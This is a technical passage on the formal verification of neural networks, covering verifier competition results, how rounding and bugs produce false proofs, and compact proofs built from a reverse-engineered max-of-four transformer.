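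The 94% doesn't estimate how a verifier would do on a new network, partly because almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Some other benchmarks exclude easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team designed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. The team proposed seven of the 2026 benchmarks, so its tool may be better prepared for those seven than its rivals are.

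### Large networks and large regions

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten benchmarks. M stands for million, and "varying inputs" is the number of values that the queries allow to change.

| Benchmark | Year | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2025 | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 2026 | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
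| ACAS Xu | 2025 | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 2026 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2026 | 0.9M–1.8M | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2025 | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 2026 | 3.6M | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 2025 | 33,000–37M | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
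| Image generators | 2025 | 0.5M–68M | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 2026 | 138M | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in either competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it in 2026, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. Each proof covers one photograph and a stated set of changes to it, which can affect anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

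The networks for databases and video streaming have up to 37 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every query about them in 2025. For the database indexes, it proved that the prediction error stays within a given limit over a range of inputs. Some of the other certificates are proofs that a larger input gives a larger output.

These networks are thousands of times larger than those for ACAS Xu, so parameter count alone doesn't determine what a verifier can do. Changing one pixel of a colour image varies only three numbers, so most neurons may stay on one side of zero. The TinyImageNet network has about a fortieth of VGG-16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 23 of the 200 queries about it undecided.

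Some regions are physically tiny. In one benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries in 2025, on networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The controller certificates cover entire state spaces, but only for networks of up to about 4,000 parameters.

Older problems have become much easier. Some of the ACAS Xu queries originally took days, and a few never finished. In 2025, three verifiers each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2026, the organisers adopted a query language that can describe several networks, or several copies of one, in a single query, which is needed to state robustness at all inputs at once. On two ACAS Xu benchmarks available only in the new language, α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries, with 46 proofs and 54 counterexamples.

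A counterexample may also not correspond to a real input. The sentence classifiers take embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of generated variants with the same meaning. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. These counterexamples lie among the embeddings of real sentences, but they may not match any sentence a person could type.

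### Why transformers are harder

In an ordinary layer, each weight is a fixed number, so a weighted sum is linear and the verifier can handle it exactly. In an attention layer, the network computes the weights from the input. For each position in the sequence, it derives two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, and each term of that dot product multiplies two quantities that vary with the input.

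Suppose that q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k between k₁ and k₂. Since q − q₁ and k₂ − k are never negative, neither is their product. Expanding it gives an upper bound on qk that is linear in q and k:

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂

Starting from (q₂ − q)(k − k₁) gives another:

qk ≤ k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁

Each bound is a plane that touches the curved surface of qk along two edges of the rectangle of possible values and lies above it elsewhere. The largest error of either plane is (q₂ − q₁)(k₂ − k₁), the product of the widths of the two ranges.

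Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a leading earlier method always uses the first plane, although the second is sometimes better. Using whichever plane is lower at each point gives a tighter bound everywhere, with at most a quarter of the error, but this bound is not linear because it has a crease where the planes meet. Carrying such bounds through many layers would make the number of planes grow exponentially.

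Their solution is to express the crease with a ReLU. Write U₁ and U₂ for the two upper bounds. Then

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line of slope α, as in CROWN, gives the linear upper bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. At α = 0 this is U₁, the earlier method's bound, and at α = 1 it is U₂, the other plane.

For example, let q = x and k = −x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product is −x², which is never above 0. The two planes become 1 + 2x and 1 − 2x, so each alone gives an upper bound of 3. Mixing them equally, with α = 0.5, cancels x and lowers the bound to 1. If the verifier also splits the query at x = 0, the first plane gives exactly 0 for positive x, and the second does so for negative x.

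Liu and colleagues offer two versions of the method. One picks a plane by a simple rule based on the range of U₁ − U₂. The other uses gradient steps to search for good slopes and stops once it has a proof. They tested both on ten models that classify the sentiment of text, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. The 1,400 tasks were to determine how far the embeddings of selected words could move without changing the classification. Their method gave more precise results than the earlier one on most tasks but took longer. Such a certificate covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within the certified distance.

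After computing the scores, the attention layer applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose there are two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, but the two must add up to 1. A verifier that bounds them separately allows both to be 0.88. If both positions carry the value 1, the true weighted average is 1, but the separate bounds allow 1.76. In general, the values being averaged also depend on the input, which adds a second set of products.

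Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from each number in a list and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. The divisor varies with the input and can be close to zero. In the extreme case of two numbers, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller −1, however close they were, so a tiny change can swap the outputs. Practical versions add a small constant to reduce this effect.

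Splitting into cases also helps less with a product of two variables than with ReLU, because no split makes the product exactly linear. Halving the range of q only halves the largest error of each plane, so the verifier has to keep splitting to reduce the error further. α,β-CROWN applies branch and bound to such functions through an extension called GenBaB.

The competition's vision transformers come from the work on GenBaB. They have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it uses fixed numbers. In each query, every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image can vary by 1/255 of its range, and the time limit is 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 queries in 2025 and 123 of 200 in 2026. On the TinyImageNet network, which has about 50 times as many parameters, it proved 139 of the 162 queries for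 which it found no counterexample. The two sets of queries differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with attention being the obstacle.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported a far better result in 2026, returning "proved" for all 200 transformer queries. If these proofs are right, they are a large advance. However, the benchmark's designers had removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and no tool has since found one for the remaining images. A program that always answered "proved" without doing any calculation would therefore have received the same score. On the sentence classifiers, ACT proved only 139 queries, a third of α,β-CROWN's total. Its result on transformers needs independent confirmation.

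### How "proved" can be wrong

The soundness theorems apply to algorithms that calculate with exact real numbers. Computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a network's output might be 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004, which is exactly 1.008. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01.

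The property that the output is at most 1.005 is false, but a verifier that adds its upper bounds from left to right gets 1.00 and reports a proof. One remedy is to round every upper bound upward, which here gives a looser but valid bound of 1.02. PyRAT's developers state that their tool keeps its bounds valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Real computers keep many more digits, but rounding still had a large effect on the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results twice. They first required an exact violation on their own machines, then allowed a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for NNV. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its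 developer describes its proofs as unsound.

All 19 of NNV's wrong answers were on the CIFAR-100 networks. NNV reported 190 proofs for the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so their results conflicted on at least 19 queries. The benchmark's designers had deliberately kept images with known counterexamples, which made up around 18% of the set, so the 190 proofs could not all be right. NNV came first on this benchmark under exact scoring and last under the tolerant version. NNV's methods include a statistical one that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

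Allowing a tolerance changes the query. A property can be true as stated but false under slightly looser conditions, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region, and they recomputed its output with a fixed version of standard software. The counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if the recomputed output violated the property exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received its points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle whether the property holds in exact arithmetic.

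Programming errors are the other source of false proofs. They are difficult to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer to a hard query. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by using queries whose answers their designers know in advance. One encodes 100 3-SAT problems, some with as many as 100 variables. In 2026, four verifiers solved all of them correctly, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

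The other, SoundnessBench, uses networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. In 2025, all 50 of its queries had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 other queries as proved, and CORA found none and reported 18 queries as proved. Under exact scoring, the organisers awarded points for the two tools' 30 false proofs. With the tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT's count of wrong answers rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, which suggests that the counterexamples lay too close to the boundary to pass the exact check.

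The 2026 version mixed true and false properties. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on its 60 queries, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the regular track. That error kept α,β-CROWN out of first place on the benchmark, where it scored 440 points with 59 correct answers, while Vibecheck scored 530 with 53 correct answers and none wrong.

An error in the competition's tables can be a faulty counterexample or a false proof. A tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers in 2026 because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such a bug is easy to catch because the organisers rerun the network on each counterexample, but a false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample to the same query. Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the regular track. That is encouraging for a program written with an AI model in two months, but it doesn't rule out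 false proofs on queries where no tool found a counterexample.

Developers can also test a verifier's internal calculations. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values fall within the ranges it has computed. Any value outside its range reveals a mistake. Even if every sampled value falls within its range, the ranges may still be wrong for some other input.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

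A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof so that a small, independent program can check it. The checker doesn't have to search for good splits or slopes, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier then leads to a rejected proof instead of a false theorem.

The earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows what such a record could contain. To prove y ≤ 0.6 for x from −1 to 1, the verifier records a split at x = 0 and, for the positive case, a slope of 1 for the lower line of the second neuron. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region and that the slope lies between 0 and 1. It then recalculates the upper bounds on y for the two cases, which are 0 and 0.5, both below 0.6. In a deeper network, the record must also justify the range of each hidden neuron and, where a split restricts the inputs,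 include the multipliers β.

Size is the main difficulty. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per query on average. Only the cases that remain at the end of the search, about half the total, need a bound in the record. With 1,000 four-byte slopes per case, 104,000 cases would take about 400 megabytes for a single image.

A shorter record may prove the same property, because a search often makes unnecessary splits. In the two-neuron example, a better first split cuts the number of final cases from four to two. A program could look for ways to shorten the record after the search has finished, but this would take more computation.

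The competition doesn't yet require tools to submit proofs of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe that requirement as a longer-term goal and cite research from 2022 onward on producing such proofs, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. For now, "proved" in the competition's results means that a tool reported proving the property and no accepted counterexample contradicted it.

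## Building a proof from a reverse-engineered mechanism

A verifier finds the cases for its proof by automatic search. Gross and colleagues chose theirs by hand, using what they had learned about how their small transformer finds the largest of four numbers. They split the network's computation into separate paths and worked out what each path does. Then they wrote a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, proved that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, and ran the program.

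The 151 trained transformers differ only in their random seed. Each reads the four numbers as tokens and produces a logit for each of the 64 possible answers. Each model has one attention head, which computes a single set of attention weights, and no ReLU neurons. It represents each token as a list of 32 numbers and has 8,320 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible ones, and the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences on average.

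The model gives its answer at the last position, so the last token helps determine how the model distributes its attention, in addition to being one of the four candidates for the largest number.

### Splitting the computation into paths

Softmax is the only nonlinear step in this model. Every other step multiplies by a fixed matrix, so one can multiply consecutive matrices together in advance. This separates the computation into three paths. The query-key (QK) circuit calculates the attention scores. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what each position adds to the logits when the model attends to it. The direct path connects the last token to the logits without going through the attention layer.

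Each token enters the model as the sum of two lists of numbers, one for its value and one for its position. The QK and OV circuits therefore each split into a part for values and a part for positions, which makes five matrices in all.

| Matrix | Label in the paper | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token attention | EQKE | 64 × 64 | The score a token receives, for a given last token |
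| Position attention | EQKP | 64 × 4 | The score a position receives, for a given last token |
| Token output | EVOU | 64 × 64 | What attending to a token adds to one logit |
| Position output | PVOU | 4 × 64 | What attending to a position adds to one logit |
| Direct path | EU | 64 × 64 | What the last token adds to one logit |

For tokens t₁ to t₄, the model computes

logits = Σᵢ aᵢ × (token output for tᵢ + position output for i) + direct path for t₄

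where the attention weights aᵢ come from adding the two attention scores for each position, dividing by √32 and applying softmax. This is an exact rewriting of the model, with no approximation so far.

### Finding out what each path does

Gross and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the token attention matrix. This method writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, with a singular value that measures the piece's size. Across the 151 models, the largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the second about 13, so one piece accounts for almost the entire matrix.

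In that piece, the numbers for the last token are nearly constant, while the numbers for the token receiving attention rise steadily with its value. The model therefore attends more to larger tokens, whatever the last token is. After division by √32, the score rises by about 1.24 on average each time the token's value increases by one. Because softmax is exponential, each such increase multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

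In the sequence 30, 30, 33, 30, for example, the 33 receives about 39 times as much attention as each 30, or 93% of the total. In 32, 32, 33, 32, the 33 receives only 53%, so near ties are the difficult cases.

In most rows of the token output matrix, the largest entry is the one for the row's own token. Attending to a token therefore raises that token's logit the most, so the model copies the token it attends to. This fails for tokens up to about 6, but the largest number is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

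The other three matrices have small entries. When the researchers set the position attention matrix to zero, average accuracy only changed from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This result supports the interpretation but, like any patching test, does not prove a bound.

### Turning the interpretation into a program and a theorem

In the paper's notation, C is the program and Q is the argument establishing, for any weights, that

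C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the model with those weights

The interpretation guides the design of C, but C's bound is valid even if the interpretation is wrong. If a model attended to the smallest token instead of the largest, C would return a poor but still valid bound. The researchers could therefore run the same programs on all 151 models after examining one of them closely.

The simplest C is the exhaustive run over every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations by the paper's estimate.

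A shorter computation has to handle many sequences at once. Wherever C doesn't calculate something exactly, it uses the possible value that would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, and it resembles patching with a worst-case replacement. If the model still answers correctly with the worst value, it also answers correctly with the real one.

A wrong answer's lead is its logit minus the right answer's logit. The model is correct when every wrong answer's lead is negative. Suppose that attending to each of the four positions would add 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2 to some wrong answer's lead. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the positions can add at most 0.3 in total. C can use 0.3 for every sequence and overestimate the lead only slightly, because the position effects are small.

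The same shortcut fails for the token output matrix. In the worst case, all the attention would go to the most harmful token and none to the largest one, so the proved accuracy would be 0%. C has to account for the largest token attracting most of the attention.

Like the soundness theorems for verifiers, Q ignores rounding. Gross and colleagues describe two error bounds that would account for it but leave them to future work. They prove the theorem in detail for their most accurate short program and only sketch the proof for the faster ones. Their results are therefore not fully formal proofs about the software that runs.

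### The cubic proof

The first large saving comes from showing that a sequence with several different smaller tokens is never worse than every sequence in which those tokens are all the same. For a given last token and wrong answer, let v be what a token would add to the lead if it had all the attention, and let w be the exponential of its attention score. Leaving out the direct path and the position effects, the lead is

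Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ

Suppose a three-token sequence ends with its largest token, which has w = 1 and v = −20. Each of the other two positions can hold either token x (w = 0.3, v = 10) or token y (w = 0.05, v = 30).

| Other two tokens | Numerator | Denominator | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | −14 | 1.6 | −8.75 |
| x and y | −15.5 | 1.35 | −11.5 |
| y and y | −17 | 1.1 | −15.5 |

The numerator and denominator in the middle row are each the average of those in the other two rows, so the lead for the mixed sequence must lie between the other two leads. If the model is correct on both the sequence with two x's and the sequence with two y's, it is also correct on the mixed one. C can't simply look for the token with the worst output. In this example, y has the higher v, but x does more harm because it draws six times as much attention.

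Repeating the argument reduces every sequence to what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last, and one other. They describe this as a form of convexity of softmax. The conclusion still holds when differences in attention between positions turn the plain average into a weighted one, but the order of the tokens then matters too. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order keeps equal tokens together when the positions are sorted by the attention they attract, so C checks only two orders.

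C then counts the correct sequences. Suppose the largest token is 40, the last token is 25, and two of the other three positions hold tokens below 40. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. C tests each of the 40 smaller tokens in a pure sequence that contains two copies of it. If 38 pass, every sequence whose two smaller tokens are both among those 38 is correct, so C counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences as correct. The two failures remove almost 10% of the 4,800 sequences from the count, even if the model gets most of the excluded sequences right.

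For sequences of four, C checks about 179,000 combinations of the largest token, the last token, the other token and how many times that other token appears, instead of 16.8 million sequences. It also computes the five matrices once and reuses them. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which gives the proof its name.

This proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, about four million times fewer than the exhaustive run, and gives an average lower bound of 0.9531 on accuracy. With the same amount of computation, running the model on one sequence after another would prove a lower bound of less than 0.0001%.

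The advantage grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models in four other settings and reused their proof strategies. The cubic proof gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1% for sequences of length 5, 91.4% for length 10 and 88.4% for length 20, in under two minutes. Running the model on every sequence of length 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, so they could only estimate those models' true accuracy from samples, which gave 99.5%.

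### Grouping the smaller tokens

A sub-cubic proof can't examine every combination of three tokens. For a given largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens, the sub-cubic C groups all tokens that are at least some gap g below the largest. It combines the strongest attention any token in the group can receive with the most harmful output any of them can have. These two values may come from different tokens, so the worst case may not correspond to any real sequence.

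The interpretation explains why this crude treatment can still work. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, attending fully to the largest token typically puts the right answer at least 7 ahead of every wrong one. Attending to a smaller token could favour a wrong answer by up to about 43, if one takes the difference between that token's highest and lowest outputs. Let s be the share of attention on the largest token. Ignoring the position effects and the direct path, the model is certain to be correct if

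−7s + 43(1 − s) < 0

which requires s to be above 86%. With three smaller tokens, all at the same distance below the largest, that share is about 53% for a gap of 1, 79% for a gap of 2 and 93% for a gap of 3. In this rough calculation, a gap of 3 is enough.

The gaps that worked for the real model were typically between 1 and 5. C counts any sequence with a rival closer than the gap as wrong, even though the model usually answers it correctly. This requirement excluded about 6.9% of all sequences, before any other source of looseness.

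Finding the best gaps can take longer than running the model on every sequence. This search doesn't lengthen the proof, because Q holds for any gaps and a poor choice only weakens the bound, as with the slopes in α-CROWN.

With four tokens, the grouping leaves about 6,300 combinations to check, compared with about 179,000 in the cubic proof. But C also has to combine the attention, output and direct-path contributions without looping over three tokens at once, and doing this carelessly makes the bound much weaker.

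### The mean+diff trick

Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but only have enough compute to examine two variables at a time. If each variable has 64 possible values, all three together have 262,144 combinations, while the two pairs have 8,192 in total. The naive method minimizes f and g separately and adds the results. The sum is a valid lower bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y.

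In this example, y can be 1 or 2, and g has two possible values at each y:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of f over x | 0 | 10 |
| Values of g | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Mean of g over z | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of f + mean of g | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| g minus its mean | −0.5 or 0.5 | −0.5 or 0.5 |

The lowest values of f and g are both 0, so the naive bound is 0. But f is 0 only at y = 1, where g is at least 10, and g is 0 only at y = 2, where f is at least 10. The true minimum is 10.

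The mean+diff trick moves the mean of g into the first calculation:

min(f + g) ≥ min(f + mean of g) + min(g − mean of g)

The first term on the right is 10.5 and the second is −0.5, so the bound is 10. Most of g's dependence on y is now in the first term, where it must use the same value of y as f. Only the small remainder can still use a different value. Interval bound propagation also lets the same variable take different values in different places.

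The inequality holds for any f and g, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It helps when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. Otherwise, it can give a worse bound than the naive method. C uses the corresponding inequality for maxima to find an upper limit on a wrong answer's lead.

Interpreting the model showed that the last token barely affects its attention, so C can average over that token and treat the deviations separately. This raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702, while the number of operations stayed at about 2²¹.

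### Bounding a product without calculating it

Some of the remaining work is multiplying out the matrices. The token attention matrix is a product of four smaller ones, but a single piece makes up nearly all of it. C can calculate this piece with little computation and bound the rest. Only differences between scores for the same last token matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

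Gross and colleagues bound such differences with what they call the max row-diff trick. Let a be a row of numbers and B a matrix. The largest difference between any two entries of aB is at most

Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B)

For example, let the rows of B be (3, 1) and (5, 4). The differences within the rows are 2 and 1. If a = (1, 2), then aB = (13, 9), and the true difference of 4 equals the bound, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1. If a = (1, −2), then aB = (−7, −7). The true difference is now 0 because the rows' contributions cancel, but the bound is still 4 because it ignores the signs in a.

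The trick is faster than multiplying the matrices in full, which takes 131,072 multiplications for a 64 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 64 one. It finds the spread of each row of the second matrix once, then combines those 32 spreads with each row of the first, which takes a few thousand operations.

In the closely studied model, entries in the same row of the attention remainder differ by at most 1.85. A standard bound based on singular values gives 10.7, while the row-diff trick gives 7.9. Dividing 7.9 by √32 gives about 1.4, slightly more than the score difference between neighbouring numbers, so C must allow for an error that could cancel the largest token's advantage over the number just below it.

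The researchers also used the trick on the direct path, whose entries are small but could still add up unfavourably. They could not use it on the OV circuit, where every proof still multiplies out the full token output matrix. They knew that the matrix copies tokens, but not how the model copies 64 different tokens through lists of only 32 numbers.

### Length against tightness

The table gives the average results for sequences of four tokens. In the growth column, v is the number of possible tokens, k is the length of the sequence and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The researchers rounded the last two columns to the nearest power of two.

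| Proof | Growth of computation | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive run | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
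| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

"Low-rank" means that C calculates only the largest pieces of a matrix and bounds the rest. A low-rank attention proof that used singular values alone averaged 0.284, compared with 0.675 with the tricks. Proofs that bound the attention remainder factor by factor fall to about 0.3 because the worst-case errors compound.

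The cubic proof takes far less computation than the exhaustive run, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof cuts computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. For sequences of four, the cubic proof is clearly the better choice for anyone who wants a guarantee, since 34 million operations take very little time.

At this size, the low-rank proofs take about as many operations as the plain sub-cubic proof, or more, and give worse bounds. They make parts of the computation grow more slowly, but all of them still include the v²d term for the OV circuit. They are useful because they test whether knowledge of a component can replace a full calculation of it.

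### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding. They define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. To calculate it, they divide the proof into parts whose structure it uses and parts it treats as black boxes. Each black box contributes one dimension for every number needed to specify its outputs on all its inputs. For instance, a black box that maps each of 64 tokens to two numbers contributes 128 dimensions.

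The exhaustive proof treats the whole model as one black box that maps each of 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits, which makes 64⁵ (2³⁰) numbers. The cubic proof uses the division into paths but treats the five matrices as black boxes. They have 12,800 entries in total, which rounds to the 2¹⁴ in the table. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ dimensions unexplained.

Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions also take fewer operations. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and there are two reasons not to read more into it. Part of it follows from the definition, because a proof has to examine its black boxes entry by entry, and larger ones take more computation. The 102 strategies are also far from independent. Two are the exhaustive and cubic proofs, and the other 100 each combine one of ten ways of handling the attention remainder with one of five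 ways of handling the direct path, with or without mean+diff.

Most of the correlation comes from the large differences between the exhaustive, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Within the sub-cubic group, the correlation can disappear. The low-rank attention proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof, but takes about twice as many operations.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction in computation comes from understanding these particular models. The largest reduction, from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ operations, relies mainly on a theorem about softmax that applies to any transformer with this architecture. The learned algorithm affects how tight the cubic bound is, since a model that used positions heavily would get a looser one. The sub-cubic proofs depend on the algorithm more directly, because they group tokens by size to match how the model attends to them.

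Further support comes from the OV circuit, the component whose internal workings the researchers understood least and whose part of the proof they couldn't shorten. A proof can also reveal structure in a model. When the researchers replaced each row of the direct-path matrix with the average row, the bound hardly changed, which shows that the direct path depends little on the last token. Comparing many proofs of the same model can similarly indicate which matrices share a pattern worth separating out. But the researchers acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the models.

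### Testing whether a more faithful explanation gives a better bound

An explanation is more faithful the more closely it matches what happens inside the model. One measure of faithfulness for the claim that a single rank-one component describes the token attention matrix is the ratio of the matrix's first singular value to its second. This ratio averaged about 620 across the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 130. If faithfulness affects how tight the bounds are, the same proof should give tighter bounds for models with higher ratios.

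Gross and colleagues found this pattern. It was clearest for the proofs that bound the attention remainder by its largest singular value. They fitted a straight line to those results:

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

where tightness is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy. The line's R², the share of the variation in tightness that it accounts for, was 0.41. In the other four settings, with longer sequences or more tokens, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

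The effect has the expected direction in all five settings, but it is moderate. A one-standard-deviation difference in the ratio corresponds to a difference of only about 0.026 in tightness, and more than half the variation comes from something else. The connection is also partly built into the method, because a larger second singular value means a larger remainder, and this proof uses the size of the remainder directly as its allowance for error. The result therefore confirms that a failure of this explanation weakens this bound, but it is less informative about whether faithful explanations of other kinds would lead to better proofs.

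Within a class of proofs, more faithful explanations go with tighter bounds. Across classes, however, shorter proofs go with looser bounds, and the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest because they also leave out the most detail. Gross and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) show in *Evaluating Explanations* why it would be useful to judge explanations by the proofs they yield. Two research teams had explained the same model in ways that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and success on new observations, and call compact proofs promising because they take many of these into account. Their assessment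 isn't fully independent, since Jaburi contributed the text of one of the proofs in Gross and colleagues' paper. It also leaves open how to weigh a proof's length against the tightness of its bound. If one explanation yields a bound of 0.95 in 2²⁵ operations and another yields 0.70 in 2²¹, neither is better on both measures. A clear ranking requires two proofs of similar length or two bounds of similar tightness.

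## Handling what the explanation leaves out

An explanation of a network is rarely exact. In the largest-of-four transformers, a single piece describes nearly all of the token attention matrix, but a proof still has to allow for the rest. If the proof doesn't calculate the rest, the allowance can be large enough to make the bound useless.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. A structureless error is a part of the model that the explanation leaves out and that has no known pattern, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. These errors compound when several are multiplied together.

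### Worst cases multiply while real errors cancel

Let P be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let N be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Their product PN is the identity matrix. PNPN and any longer chain of PN pairs are therefore also the identity, so no entry in these products exceeds 1.

A proof that uses the sizes of the entries but not their signs must allow for an entry of 4 in PN, 24 in PNPN and 816 in a chain of eight matrices.

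These matrices cancel perfectly, whereas random errors cancel only in part. A sum of 32 equal-sized terms with random signs is typically about √32, or 5.7, times as large as one term, but in the worst case it is 32 times as large. Multiplying four matrices with 32 numbers in each shared dimension involves three such sums in succession, so the worst case can be about 5.7³, or 180, times as large as the typical one.

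The token attention matrix is a product of four matrices like this. Gross and colleagues split each factor into one or two simple leading pieces and a remainder. Multiplying these out gives 36 terms, 35 of which contain at least one leading piece and take little computation. The last term is the product of the four remainders, which look like random noise.

In the model that the researchers studied most closely, entries in the same row of this last term differ by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a token's attention score rises by about 7 when its value increases by one, so the term has little effect. But finding that maximum requires multiplying the four remainders together, which the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. The table shows what happens when a proof uses less information.

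| How the proof bounds the last term | Difference it must allow for | Gap needed below the largest number | Share of sequences with that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the remainders and reads off the entries | 1.85 | 3 | 88% |
| Multiplies the remainders and takes the largest singular value | 10.7 | 4 | 83% |
| Multiplies the four largest singular values | 43 | 9 | 59% |
| Applies the row-diff trick factor by factor | 97 | 17 | 32% |
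| Multiplies the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 393 | About 0% |

The last two columns are rough estimates. In the earlier calculation for this model, a gap of about 2.4 between the largest number and its rivals was enough with no error to allow for. Each 7 units of allowance adds 1 to that gap, which is then rounded up to a whole number. The estimate for the row-diff trick is close to the average bound of 0.316 from the proofs that handle attention this way, although those proofs are also loose for other reasons.

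The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A program can compute it by reading each entry once, so it suits a short proof. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, and for noise it is much larger. The remainders' largest singular values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, while their Frobenius norms are about 10, 4, 4 and 10. Each norm is only two or three times the corresponding singular value, but the product of the four norms is more than 60 times the product of the singular values.

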